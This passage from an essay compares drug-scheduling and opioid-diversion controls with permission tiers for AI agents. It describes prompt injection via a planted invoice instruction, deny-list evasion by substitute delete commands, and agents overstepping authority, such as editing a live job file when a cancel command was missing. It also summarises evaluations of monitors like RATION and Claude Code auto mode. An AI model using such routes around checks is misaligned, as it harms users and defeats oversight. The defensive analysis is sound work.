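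A 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and that use had fallen among adults generally. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people. The Office for National Statistics recorded 123 deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales in 2016, 61 in 2017 and 125 in 2018. The law largely ended open sales, but these figures show no lasting fall in deaths.

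New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 banned unapproved products but let a manufacturer get approval by showing that a product posed no more than a low risk of harm. While officials set up the scheme, they let several dozen existing products stay on sale under interim approvals.

After a public outcry, Parliament canceled all the interim approvals in May 2014. It also barred regulators from relying on animal tests as evidence in favor of a product. Manufacturers could hardly show that a new drug was low-risk without such tests. Five years after the Act passed, no product had won full approval, so the approval scheme was in practice a ban.

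Illegal synthetic cannabinoids remained available, and New Zealand's chief coroner provisionally linked 40 to 45 deaths to them in the year from June 2017. The law may not have caused those deaths, since unusually potent versions were reaching other countries too. But the country never found out whether approved, low-risk products would have drawn people away from the illegal ones.

### Default refusal and the problem of code

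An agent builder can refuse by default more effectively than a government can. The UK's ban moved sales from shops to street dealers, but an agent cannot call a tool that nobody has connected. The builder also knows when it connects a new tool, while the DEA may learn of a new drug only after people have begun to take it. If an agent has ten fixed tools, refusing an eleventh until someone has rated it may mean a wait of only a few days.

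Refusal is much harder to apply to the office agent's "run code" action, because the agent could write an unlimited number of programs, and each is in effect a new action. To total this month's invoices, it may write a script that has never existed before, and next month it may write a different one. If the builder allows only scripts that someone has already reviewed, the agent cannot run anything it has just written, which is most of what the tool is for.

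The builder could instead use a deny-list, which permits all programs except those that contain forbidden commands. An agent can get around a deny-list as easily as a chemist gets around a drug schedule. A rule that blocks `rm` doesn't match `find . -delete` or a Python call to `os.remove`, which can also delete files. The agent can evade the rule without intending to. If `rm` fails, it may look for another way to delete the file because it is trying to finish its task.

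### Three ways to handle a new tool

Suppose the company's email provider releases a tool called "create mail rule", and someone connects it to the office agent. The tool can sort a supplier's messages into a folder. It can also forward every future message to an outside address.

**The agent can refuse an unlisted action until someone rates it.** The reviewer would rate the tool's two very different actions separately. On the four criteria used earlier, a rule that sorts mail might score 2 for data and 1 for everything else, an average of 1.25, which is in the low tier. A rule that forwards mail outside might score 2 for reach and 3 for everything else, an average of 2.75, which is in the high tier. The builder could then allow sorting and require approval for forwarding.

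If nobody reviews the tool by the deadline, it should stay blocked, just as a missed deadline would have made GHB a controlled drug. To avoid New Zealand's mistake, the builder also needs a test that a safe tool can pass, such as a week of trouble-free use on a dummy mailbox. Blocking the tool protects the company only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. If the agent can run code that reaches the mail server, it could write a script that creates the same forwarding rule while the tool is still waiting for review.

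A model could compare the new tool with the ten actions already on the list and immediately give it the tier of the action it most resembles. From its description, "create mail rule" looks most like moving a meeting, because it changes a setting inside the company and someone can change it back in seconds. But the effect of a forwarding rule is closest to that of sending an external email, repeated for every message that arrives. A model that relied on the description could therefore put the tool in the low tier.

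The analogue law is more cautious in this respect, because it compares new substances only with drugs in the two strictest schedules, and a match can only add restrictions. A builder can copy this by blocking tools that resemble high-tier actions and never approving a tool just because it resembles a low-tier action. The vagueness that troubles courts matters less for agents, because a mistaken match delays a task such as setting up a mail rule rather than sending someone to prison.

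The same method can help with code. A model that reads a script may recognize that `os.remove` does the same job as `rm`, but it will have more trouble with a script that downloads a second program and runs it, because the dangerous code isn't in the script itself. Resemblance is therefore useful as an extra check or for deciding which new tools to review first, but too unreliable to be the only protection.

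**Confining the environment** can limit the harm from actions that are not on the list. If the mail server blocks forwarding outside the company, a rule that forwards mail to an outside address fails even when the tool that created it is in the wrong tier. Nobody has to predict every rule the agent might create. But the agent can still do harm inside the company, for example by creating a rule that moves the bank's fraud warnings to a folder nobody opens. A confined tool therefore still needs a rating for what it can do within those limits.

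Confinement is the best starting point for code. The invoice script needs copies of this month's invoices and a folder for the result. A sandbox can provide only those, with no network connection, passwords or access to the originals. The agent can then write any program, and if the program deletes every file it can find, the company loses only copies. The builder still refuses by default, but the list now contains the files and connections a program may reach. That list can be short even though the number of possible programs is unlimited.

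This becomes harder as tasks need more access, apart from the formal limits on what any boundary can guarantee. Suppose some invoices are in foreign currencies, and the script needs exchange rates from a website. If the builder gives the script network access, a faulty or malicious script could use the same connection to send the invoices out. The builder could instead have a separate, rated tool fetch the rates and save them in the sandbox, so the script never gets a connection.

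## Preventing permitted actions from being turned to forbidden ends

A correct rating and suitable controls can still fail if someone uses a permission for a purpose its author didn't intend. Drug regulators call this diversion. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) defines it as illegally obtaining legally produced controlled medicines for non-medical use. A patient who sells prescribed oxycodone to a neighbor diverts it, and so does a thief who steals it from a pharmacy.

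Diversion is a different problem from putting a drug in the wrong schedule. Oxycodone was in Schedule II, the strictest schedule for a medicine, throughout the US opioid crisis. Moving it to Schedule I would have taken it away from patients in severe pain. The failures were in how companies, doctors and pharmacies used their permissions, and in how the DEA supervised them.

### From the factory to the street

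OxyContin, the best-known oxycodone product, went on sale in 1996. Each tablet released a large dose over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). The DEA said people were diverting the drug through fraudulent prescriptions, overprescribing, theft, illegal sales and "doctor shopping", or visiting one doctor after another until one prescribes it.

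A doctor shopper deceives an honest doctor, while the owner of a pill mill knows what the prescriptions are for. In both cases the paperwork can look normal at every step from the manufacturer to the pharmacy.

Companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to US pharmacies from 2006 to 2012, according to ABC7's *Data shows flood of opioids across US, many of them generics* (2019). That is about 36 pills a year for every American. The largest manufacturer, SpecGx, made more than 28.8 billion pain pills in those years, and the largest distributor, McKesson, shipped more than 14.1 billion, WorkCompCentral reports. By 2014 the total reached about 100 billion, according to FDAnews' *New DEA Data Shows Surge of 100 Billion Opioids Over Nine Years*.

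These totals include pills that relieved real pain, so they don't show how many of them people diverted or misused. They also combine pills from two schedules, because most hydrocodone pills were still in Schedule III at the time. Oxycodone is the clearer example of diversion from a strict schedule.

### What the duty to report suspicious orders achieved

Distributors were well placed to notice diversion because they could see when a pharmacy began ordering far more than usual. A DEA rule from 1971 requires registered companies to design a system for reporting suspicious orders (Medical Xpress, 2019). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A company that judges an order suspicious must report it to the DEA and must not fill it.

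In Colorado, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances between June 2008 and May 2013. It reported 16 of them as suspicious, all related to a customer it had recently dropped. In 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle the government's claims. The Justice Department said that the company had designed a compliance program after an earlier settlement but had not fully followed it. The figures suggest that McKesson hardly used the program to screen its current customers, though they don't show how many of the other orders deserved a report.

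The DEA did little with the reports it received. Most went to its field offices, which didn't enter them in the central database. The Inspector General found that this database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Field staff at several sites couldn't find the missing reports when the auditors asked for them. According to GAO, DEA officials said that some field offices kept reports in accordion folders and that the agency rarely used the reports to generate leads. Each company also had its own criteria for reporting, so two reports might mean quite different things.

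Congress ordered the DEA to build a new central database, which opened in October 2019. The DEA asks companies that report an order there why they consider it suspicious. Using the database was voluntary at first, but the DEA now requires distributors to report there.

A distributor loses a sale whenever it refuses an order, and a better database doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Lawrence and Pozen describe a broader "pharma problem", in which drug companies have unusually strong incentives to manipulate markets and exploit consumers. An agent builder can avoid part of this conflict by having a separate program check the calls that the model proposes.

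### What monitoring programs and lawsuits changed

State prescription drug monitoring programs help doctors and pharmacists detect doctor shopping. When pharmacies dispense controlled drugs, they report it to a state database. A doctor can check the database to see whether a patient already has a similar prescription from someone else, even if the patient doesn't mention it.

The programs differ in which drugs they cover and who must consult them, and DEA investigators sometimes need a subpoena to see the records. Wosińska and Graham think the programs helped, but *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) describes the evidence for policies that restrict supply, including these programs, as mixed.

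In 2007 OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and were fined $634 million. The McKesson settlement is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than those pleas because it ended the case without a trial. More than 2,000 counties, cities and states later sued drugmakers and distributors, and a federal judge in Ohio ordered the DEA to hand over its sales data. That litigation made the pill totals above public.

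One defendant, AmerisourceBergen, used the same data in its defense. Its *Understanding the ARCOS Data* (2019) points out that the country's three biggest distributors shipped less than half of the opioids sold from 2006 to 2012. This shows that several companies shared the market and none of them saw all of it, but not whether each company screened its own orders properly.

The courts also affected how the DEA used its strongest tool, an order that immediately suspends a company's or doctor's registration. In 2012, the distributor Cardinal Health challenged one of these orders. A judge blocked the order at first, then let the DEA enforce it after seeing evidence the agency had initially left out. The DEA issued 59 suspension orders in fiscal year 2011 and only six in 2017. Officials gave the Inspector General several reasons for the drop, including the judge's criticism and the end of two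 large operations in Florida.

### When closing one route opens another

Controls on one product can push people toward a more dangerous one. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version hard to crush or dissolve. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Alpert and colleagues tested whether the new tablet caused the rise in heroin deaths by checking whether deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They did, starting the year after the change. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same course in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in misuse led to an estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied nationally, the estimate implies that the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the increase in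 heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

The study found no effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in heroin deaths and other opioid deaths largely canceled out. A Cato Institute research brief also found that heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths one for one.

In a 2016 review, Compton and colleagues disagreed, arguing that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that it rose slightly earlier but reply that this can't explain the sharp break in 2010. Their result also held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down on pill mills at about the same time, and when they accounted for monitoring programs. This makes the link to heroin convincing. The 80 percent figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from differences between states to a national trend. The early death figures also can't show whether the new tablet will save lives in the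 long run by keeping some people from ever starting.

When one way of doing a task is unavailable, an agent can likewise turn to a worse one. *RATION* tested an agent that had no defense on a task where a web page the user had named was missing. The agent did something unsafe in 83.3 percent of runs, though no attacker was involved. Unsafe behavior in these tests included trying addresses the user hadn't asked for. A builder who blocks an action should therefore test what the agent does next.

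### Controlling the ingredients

Drug law also tries to stop diversion earlier, by controlling ingredients. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant found in cold medicines, but illegal manufacturers can turn it into methamphetamine. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 requires companies that handle pseudoephedrine and other listed chemicals to keep records and make reports. They may supply only buyers who show identification and certify a lawful use. The government also estimates the country's need for pseudoephedrine and two related chemicals each year, according to DEA's *Diversion News January 2026* (2026).

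These chemicals are on separate lists from the five schedules, so a person with a cold can still buy the medicine. But manufacturers can get around the lists by changing their recipes. Alpert and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients affected prices only briefly, because producers switched to unregulated chemicals. The lists therefore need regular revision. In August 2026, for example, the DEA proposed amending one entry.

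An agent builder faces the same choice with low-tier actions. Copying a payroll table into a report and sharing a report with an outside accountant may each be routine, but together they could disclose everyone's salary. Putting both actions in the high tier would slow down ordinary work. A rule that applies only when a shared report contains payroll data would interfere much less, but it requires the software to track what went into the report.

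### How outsiders can misuse a trusted agent

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a supplier's invoice includes an instruction to forward all unpaid invoices to an outside address. The office agent has permission to read invoices and send email, so a check based only on which tool the agent uses would allow both steps. Whoever wrote the instruction has no access to the company's systems but can use the agent's.

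Programmers call the general problem the "confused deputy", a name Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

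A pharmacist who fills a convincing forged prescription is in a similar position. A way to check that the prescription came from the doctor would help, but vetting the pharmacist more thoroughly would not, because the pharmacist is properly registered and means no harm.

The problem gets harder when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the company removes the office agent's access to payroll, but the agent can still send requests to a second agent that prepares tax forms. If the second agent uses its own payroll access to answer, the office agent has in effect regained the permission it lost. To prevent this, the software can attach the office agent's permissions to the request and let the second agent use only the permissions that both agents have.

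An outsider can also exploit repetition, which made the five hundred separate deletions hard to catch. *RATION* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a company service when something goes wrong. A false log entry could lead it to restart the service so often that nobody can use it.

Checks can also miss harmful combinations if their records leave out the milder ingredient. The DEA's sales database doesn't cover benzodiazepines, Schedule IV sedatives that people often take with opioids. More than 30 percent of opioid overdoses also involve benzodiazepines. A DEA official told the Inspector General that the agency was "missing the cocktails". A company that logs only its agent's high-tier calls would likewise miss harmful combinations of high-tier and low-tier calls.

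### Defenses that consider more than the tool

A builder can apply least privilege to each task. If an employee asks the office agent to pay one supplier $300, the software can accept only that supplier's account and that amount for the rest of the task. An injected instruction to pay someone else then fails even if it fools the agent. This works less well when the user doesn't know the details in advance. An employee who says "pay whatever is due this week" leaves the agent to find the accounts and amounts in the invoices.

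Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels, such as "confidential" or "from outside the company", to each piece. When the agent combines several pieces, the result keeps all their labels. Before a call runs, the software checks the labels and might refuse to send confidential data to an outsider or to let outside text determine the recipient. But a language model draws on everything it has read, so after it reads one outside message, the software may have to treat all the model's later output as untrusted.

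Some systems deal with this by splitting the work. One part reads the untrusted text but can't take important actions, and another takes the actions but receives only selected facts. The acting part can then lack information it needs. In a test reported in *RATION*, a system called Twin Agent withheld a web page from the agent and supplied the necessary facts as hints. The agent kept trying to check the hints against the original page and never finished the task.

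A limit on accumulated risk is meant to prevent harm that builds up over many actions. The software measures the risk of each action, keeps a running total, and intervenes when the total passes a threshold. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed building acceptable risk into access decisions, but few organizations adopted the idea. The approach may suit agents better than people because an agent can take hundreds of actions in the time an employee takes a few.

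The total has to be specific enough, though. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examines limits on how often the details of a call, such as the recipient, may break the rules. In one test, the limit was 10 percent for all details combined. The system met that limit, with only 2.9 percent breaking the rules, but it let through every detail the attacker was trying to change. A separate limit for each kind of detail stopped all those violations.

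### How RATION works

RATION, a system from researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, combines task-specific permissions with limits on accumulated activity. It builds a new policy for every task from the user's request and records of similar tasks.

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email this month's invoice total to the auditor in no more than two messages. Before the agent starts, a language model called the Provisioner turns the request into rules. The recipient must be the auditor, and the agent may use the email tool at most twice. The Provisioner can also set a limit for a single action, such as $200 per transfer. It works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, not from the web pages and files the agent will read later, so an instruction injected into a file can't change the rules.

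The records supply limits that the user would not think to mention. RATION sorts past requests into categories, such as scheduling, and gives each category a list of permitted tools based on earlier runs. It also uses those runs to set limits on the number of calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outsider, and the amount of text the model processes. Each limit is normally the 95th percentile, so about 19 in 20 of the earlier runs would have stayed within it. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the loosest limits of any category.

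A separate program, the Risk Monitor, then checks every call without using a language model. If a call breaks a rule from the user's request or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. If the agent's activity passes one of the three numerical limits, the monitor pauses the call, raises that limit by half, and prompts the agent to check whether the task requires the call. The agent can then propose the call again.

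The numerical limits are therefore a series of pauses, not a firm cap. If the first limit is 10 calls, the next ones are 15, 22.5 and about 34. An agent that insisted each time could make 100 calls after six pauses. This flexibility helps when a legitimate task turns out to be long, but a builder would want a fixed limit for payments. The researchers suggest that in products with a user present, the monitor could ask the user instead of the agent.

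### How well RATION works

The researchers tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers had planted instructions:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with RATION | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
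| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION stopped nearly all the attacks in three of the tests, with little loss of ordinary work. On AgentDyn, the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 68.3 to 63.3 percent, but the drop could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. On DTap, the hardest test, about one attack in six still succeeded. A stricter defense called Tool Filter reduced that to 11.2 percent, but the agent then completed only 27.3 percent of its tasks under attack.

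The researchers also switched on RATION's controls one group at a time, using AgentDyn and the telecom tasks from DTap:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's rules for single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| The above and the user's total limits | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
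| The above and the list of tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| The above and the three activity limits | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from fairly simple rules about what the user had asked for. The activity limits, the most distinctive part of the design, stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. A builder with little time should probably start with the user's own rules.

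RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In the test with the missing web page, it reduced unsafe runs from 83.3 percent to zero, while the next best defense reduced them to 25 percent.

Attackers who know how a defense works can often find a way around it. The researchers gave automated attackers a description of RATION and up to 200 tries per task. On the telecom tasks, the most effective method succeeded 15.7 percent of the time. Every successful attack in these tests changed the descriptions of tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. In one case, a false billing rule in a description led the agent to tell a customer that a $75.89 bill was $80. The agent had used the right tool with the right customer number, so the monitor did not step in. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2 percent.

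A company might get worse results in practice, because RATION learned its limits from other tasks in the same test sets, which probably resembled the new tasks more closely than a company's past work resembles its future work. RATION also has less to check when a tool accepts any typed command, so the office agent's "run code" action would still need a sandbox. The added processing was moderate. On the telecom tasks, the models processed about a third more text than with no defense.

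### What a distributor, the DEA and an agent's operator can see

RATION depends on monitoring everything the agent does during a task. No drug distributor had a comparable view of a pharmacy's purchases. Suppose a pharmacy that normally needs 10,000 pills a month orders 10,000 from each of four distributors. Each order looks normal to the distributor filling it, but the pharmacy has bought four times what it needs.

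| Who is watching | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A distributor | Its own sales to each pharmacy | The pharmacy's orders from other distributors |
| A doctor using a state database | A patient's controlled-drug prescriptions | What the patient does with the pills |
| The DEA | Sales of the most strictly controlled drugs by all distributors | Recent sales, and many drugs in lower schedules |
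| An agent's operator | Every call the agent makes, with its arguments | What happens outside the operator's systems |

The DEA could have combined the four orders, but companies sent in their sales data monthly or quarterly, and the agency often waited a year for a complete set. In 2018 the DEA began letting distributors look up a pharmacy's total purchases, but according to GAO, they could check only one pharmacy at a time, and some distributors supplied thousands. Most of the industry representatives GAO interviewed saw little value in reporting single suspicious orders faster. One pharmacists' representative said that long-term patterns mattered more because trends take time to develop.

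Harmful patterns in an agent's work can develop within minutes, but the operator can log each call as it happens and give the permission check access to the whole log. If the office agent sent payroll data to an outsider in 40 small messages, a check on each message might find nothing unusual, but a running total would reveal the problem well before the last message. The log covers only the operator's own systems, so if the office agent sends a spreadsheet to a supplier's agent, the operator can see what it sent and when, but not where the supplier's agent sends it next.

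## Finding and weighing classification errors

A complete log helps an operator catch misuse, but it doesn't show whether an action was in the right tier. An item is under-classified if its tier is too lenient and over-classified if its tier is too strict. Drug regulators have made both errors. Researchers have begun to measure how often automatic checks on AI agents let dangerous actions through and how often they stop safe ones.

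### Hydrocodone and tramadol

Hydrocodone is an opioid for pain and coughs. Congress put hydrocodone itself in Schedule II but put tablets in Schedule III if they combined up to 15 milligrams of it with a therapeutic amount of a non-narcotic ingredient, as Vicodin did. Hydrocodone had a reputation as a "middle-level" opioid, according to *Preclinical and Clinical Pharmacology of Hydrocodone for Chronic Pain*. Congress presumably also expected the small doses and the second ingredient to discourage misuse, as some defenders of Schedule III still argued in 2014.

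The exception came to cover every hydrocodone medicine sold in the United States. All of them were Schedule III combinations until Zohydro ER went on sale in March 2014, according to the DEA's 2014 rule. Pharmacies filled nearly 137 million prescriptions for the combinations in 2013, and hydrocodone was the country's most prescribed opioid.

The DEA eventually concluded that people misused the combinations at rates similar to those for oxycodone, a Schedule II drug. It also cited estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the 80 percent of opioid patients who took low doses from a single prescriber accounted for 20 percent of prescription overdoses. By the same estimates, the 10 percent who took high doses from a single prescriber accounted for 40 percent of overdoses, so each of them was about 16 times as likely to overdose as a patient in the low-dose group. Low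 doses were much safer for each patient, but so many patients took them that the total harm was still large.

Correcting the schedule for hydrocodone combination products took ten years. After receiving a petition, the DEA first asked HHS for an evaluation in 2004, and in 2008 HHS advised leaving the products in Schedule III. The DEA asked again in 2009. An FDA advisory committee voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II in January 2013, HHS agreed that December, and the stricter controls took effect in October 2014. The DEA's rulemaking took only about seven months of the ten years.

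The FDA had trouble finding a suitable Schedule III drug to compare with the hydrocodone combinations. It rejected codeine and used oxycodone, a Schedule II drug, instead. That comparison could show that hydrocodone resembled a Schedule II drug, but not how much it differed from the other drugs in Schedule III. Many people also opposed moving the combinations to Schedule II, including in 32 of the 35 public comments from patients who took them.

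Doctors prescribed less hydrocodone after it was rescheduled and more of some other opioids, chiefly codeine, according to a review of studies cited in *Opioid deprescribing*. Among older patients with early breast cancer, hydrocodone use fell from about 55 to 40 percent, and use of other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 percent (*Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*). The rise was about half as large as the fall, so substitution can explain only part of the fall.

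Other patients responded differently. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no immediate shift among people dying of lung cancer, only a steady decline in opioid use over several years. When Australia tightened its controls on codeine, people used less of it and did not switch to other opioids, according to *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*. Regulators should therefore check for substitution after rescheduling a drug but not assume that it will cancel the benefit.

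Tramadol, a weaker opioid, had the largest increase among the breast cancer patients. It was not federally scheduled until 2014, when the DEA put it in Schedule IV. *Association between opioid analgesic therapy and initiation of buprenorphine management* reports that North Carolina's prescription data did not consistently include tramadol before it was a controlled drug. Leaving it unscheduled therefore limited the data that could have shown whether that decision was a mistake.

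### Schedule I and research

Over-classification can also make it harder to gather the evidence against it. To study psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in some mushrooms, a researcher needs approval from the state and their institution, then a DEA registration that covers the specific study plan and must be renewed every year. A trial in people also requires an application to the FDA, according to a 2024 GAO review. The FDA requires this for experimental medicines generally, so only part of the burden comes from Schedule I.

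MDMA researchers face the same DEA requirements, and cannabis researchers have faced them for decades. Ketamine can also have psychedelic effects at higher doses, but it is in Schedule III (Chambers, *Psychedelic Medicines 2024*, 2024), so its researchers avoid the Schedule I process. Nora Volkow, director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, has said that Schedule I bureaucracy deters scientists (the think tank R Street, *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research*, 2023). In a letter reported by Marijuana Moment, the heads of that institute and the National Institute of Mental Health listed registration, inspection and certification of the drugs among the added requirements.

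These requirements help create the loop that Mikos criticizes, in which Schedule I slows the trials a drug needs to leave it. Nobody can count the studies that scientists decided not to attempt, so the harm from over-classifying a drug is harder to see than deaths from an under-classified opioid.

Defenders of strict placement can reply that research continues under Schedule I. Psilocybin's share of all Schedule I research approvals rose from 5 percent in 2018 to 18 percent in 2022, according to The Microdose. Two organizations told GAO that the FDA had granted their psilocybin treatments for depression "breakthrough" status. That status speeds up development and requires promising early results in patients, which Schedule I evidently did not prevent. Schedule I also keeps a drug from reaching millions of patients before anyone knows its risks, which happened with hydrocodone.

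These are good reasons for caution about a drug that scientists barely understand, but they are weaker for drugs with a longer record, such as ecstasy and LSD, which scored near the bottom of Nutt and colleagues' harm ranking. The rise in psilocybin approvals doesn't show how much faster research would have gone under a lower schedule. A delay is easier to reverse than a death, but patients who might have benefited from a treatment still go without it.

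### Measuring both errors in a permission classifier

An agent builder can measure both errors directly by giving a classifier tasks with known answers, though those answers need checking too. Noyan's test set has 600 invented requests from employees of the fictional company. A language model labeled each request with the fewest permissions it needs, and a human reviewer independently labeled 60 of them. The two disagreed on 20 requests. After reviewing these again, the reviewer decided that the human label was wrong in 10 cases and the model's in eight, and left two undecided (Noyan).

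The design puts four permissions in a high-risk tier, eight in a medium tier and three in a low tier. A classifier reads the request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The recommended thresholds for granting a permission are 80 percent in the high-risk tier, 60 percent in the medium tier and 40 percent in the low tier. If the classifier estimates a 70 percent chance that a task needs each of external email and the internal wiki, the system grants wiki access and withholds email.

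Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that saw only six examples. The risk score in the table is the average number of points per task, with 3 points for each unneeded high-risk permission, 2 for each medium-risk one and 1 for each low-risk one.

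| Model | Thresholds (high, medium, low risk) | Tasks missing a permission they needed | Risk from unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 80%, 80%, 80% | 27% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80%, 60%, 40% | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50%, 30%, 10% | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70%, 50%, 30% | 11% | 1.12 |

Lower thresholds let more tasks finish but leave more unneeded permissions in place. Before the test, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, had to be at least 90 percent. No setting met both conditions.

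The test also showed that over-classification can improve a safety score. Noyan scored each design by the percentage of the total risk from granting every permission that it removed, so a design that granted nothing would score 100 percent. The classifier alone scored 84.2 percent. Adding fixed limits for each department raised the score to 84.4 percent, but only because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

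### Published error rates for auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. Each action that needs a check, such as a shell command, first goes to a fast filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding.

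Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the filter alone and for the full process:

| Stage | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full process | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool far less annoying but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17 percent figure comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

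Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which the company had 1,053 paid testers supervise the agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They might have been more careful, though, if their own work had been at stake. In a separate test with invented attacks, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 percent by giving it more information about the project it was protecting.

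Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague. For example, they asked it to cancel old jobs on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 changes that went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81 percent).

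Of those 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the classifier never saw. When the agent couldn't find the command for canceling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. The tiers caused those misses, because Anthropic had put project file edits in a tier too lenient for files that control live systems. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones.

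A later test explains many of these errors. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code and to two other agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that went too far. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files.

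The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent, and its false-block rate from 42 to 2 percent. Stating the rules reduced both errors, whereas changing a threshold usually reduces one by increasing the other. When the agents repeated the tasks after seeing the rules, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, these rules were complete and correct, and a busy employee might write rules that are incomplete or wrong.

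A more capable model still needed clear rules. When Claude Code used one as its checker, misses fell from 10 out of 24 to one, but false blocks in a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. The new model had refused to answer at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

Even with clear rules, a hazard rating can lead a checker to the wrong decision. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only medium-risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A low hazard rating should loosen the checks on actions that are already permitted, but it should not make a forbidden action permitted.

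### Why rare dangers make error rates misleading

The number of mistakes a check makes also depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a check is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds:

safe calls stopped = 9,990 × 5% ≈ 500 a day

dangerous calls missed = 10 × 5% = 0.5 a day

The check stops about 500 safe calls a day and misses one dangerous call every two days. It also stops an average of 9.5 dangerous calls a day, so about one in 54 stopped calls is dangerous. If a person spent a minute on each stopped call, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day.

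As with the predictors of tool risk, overall accuracy can mislead, because a check that allowed every call would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

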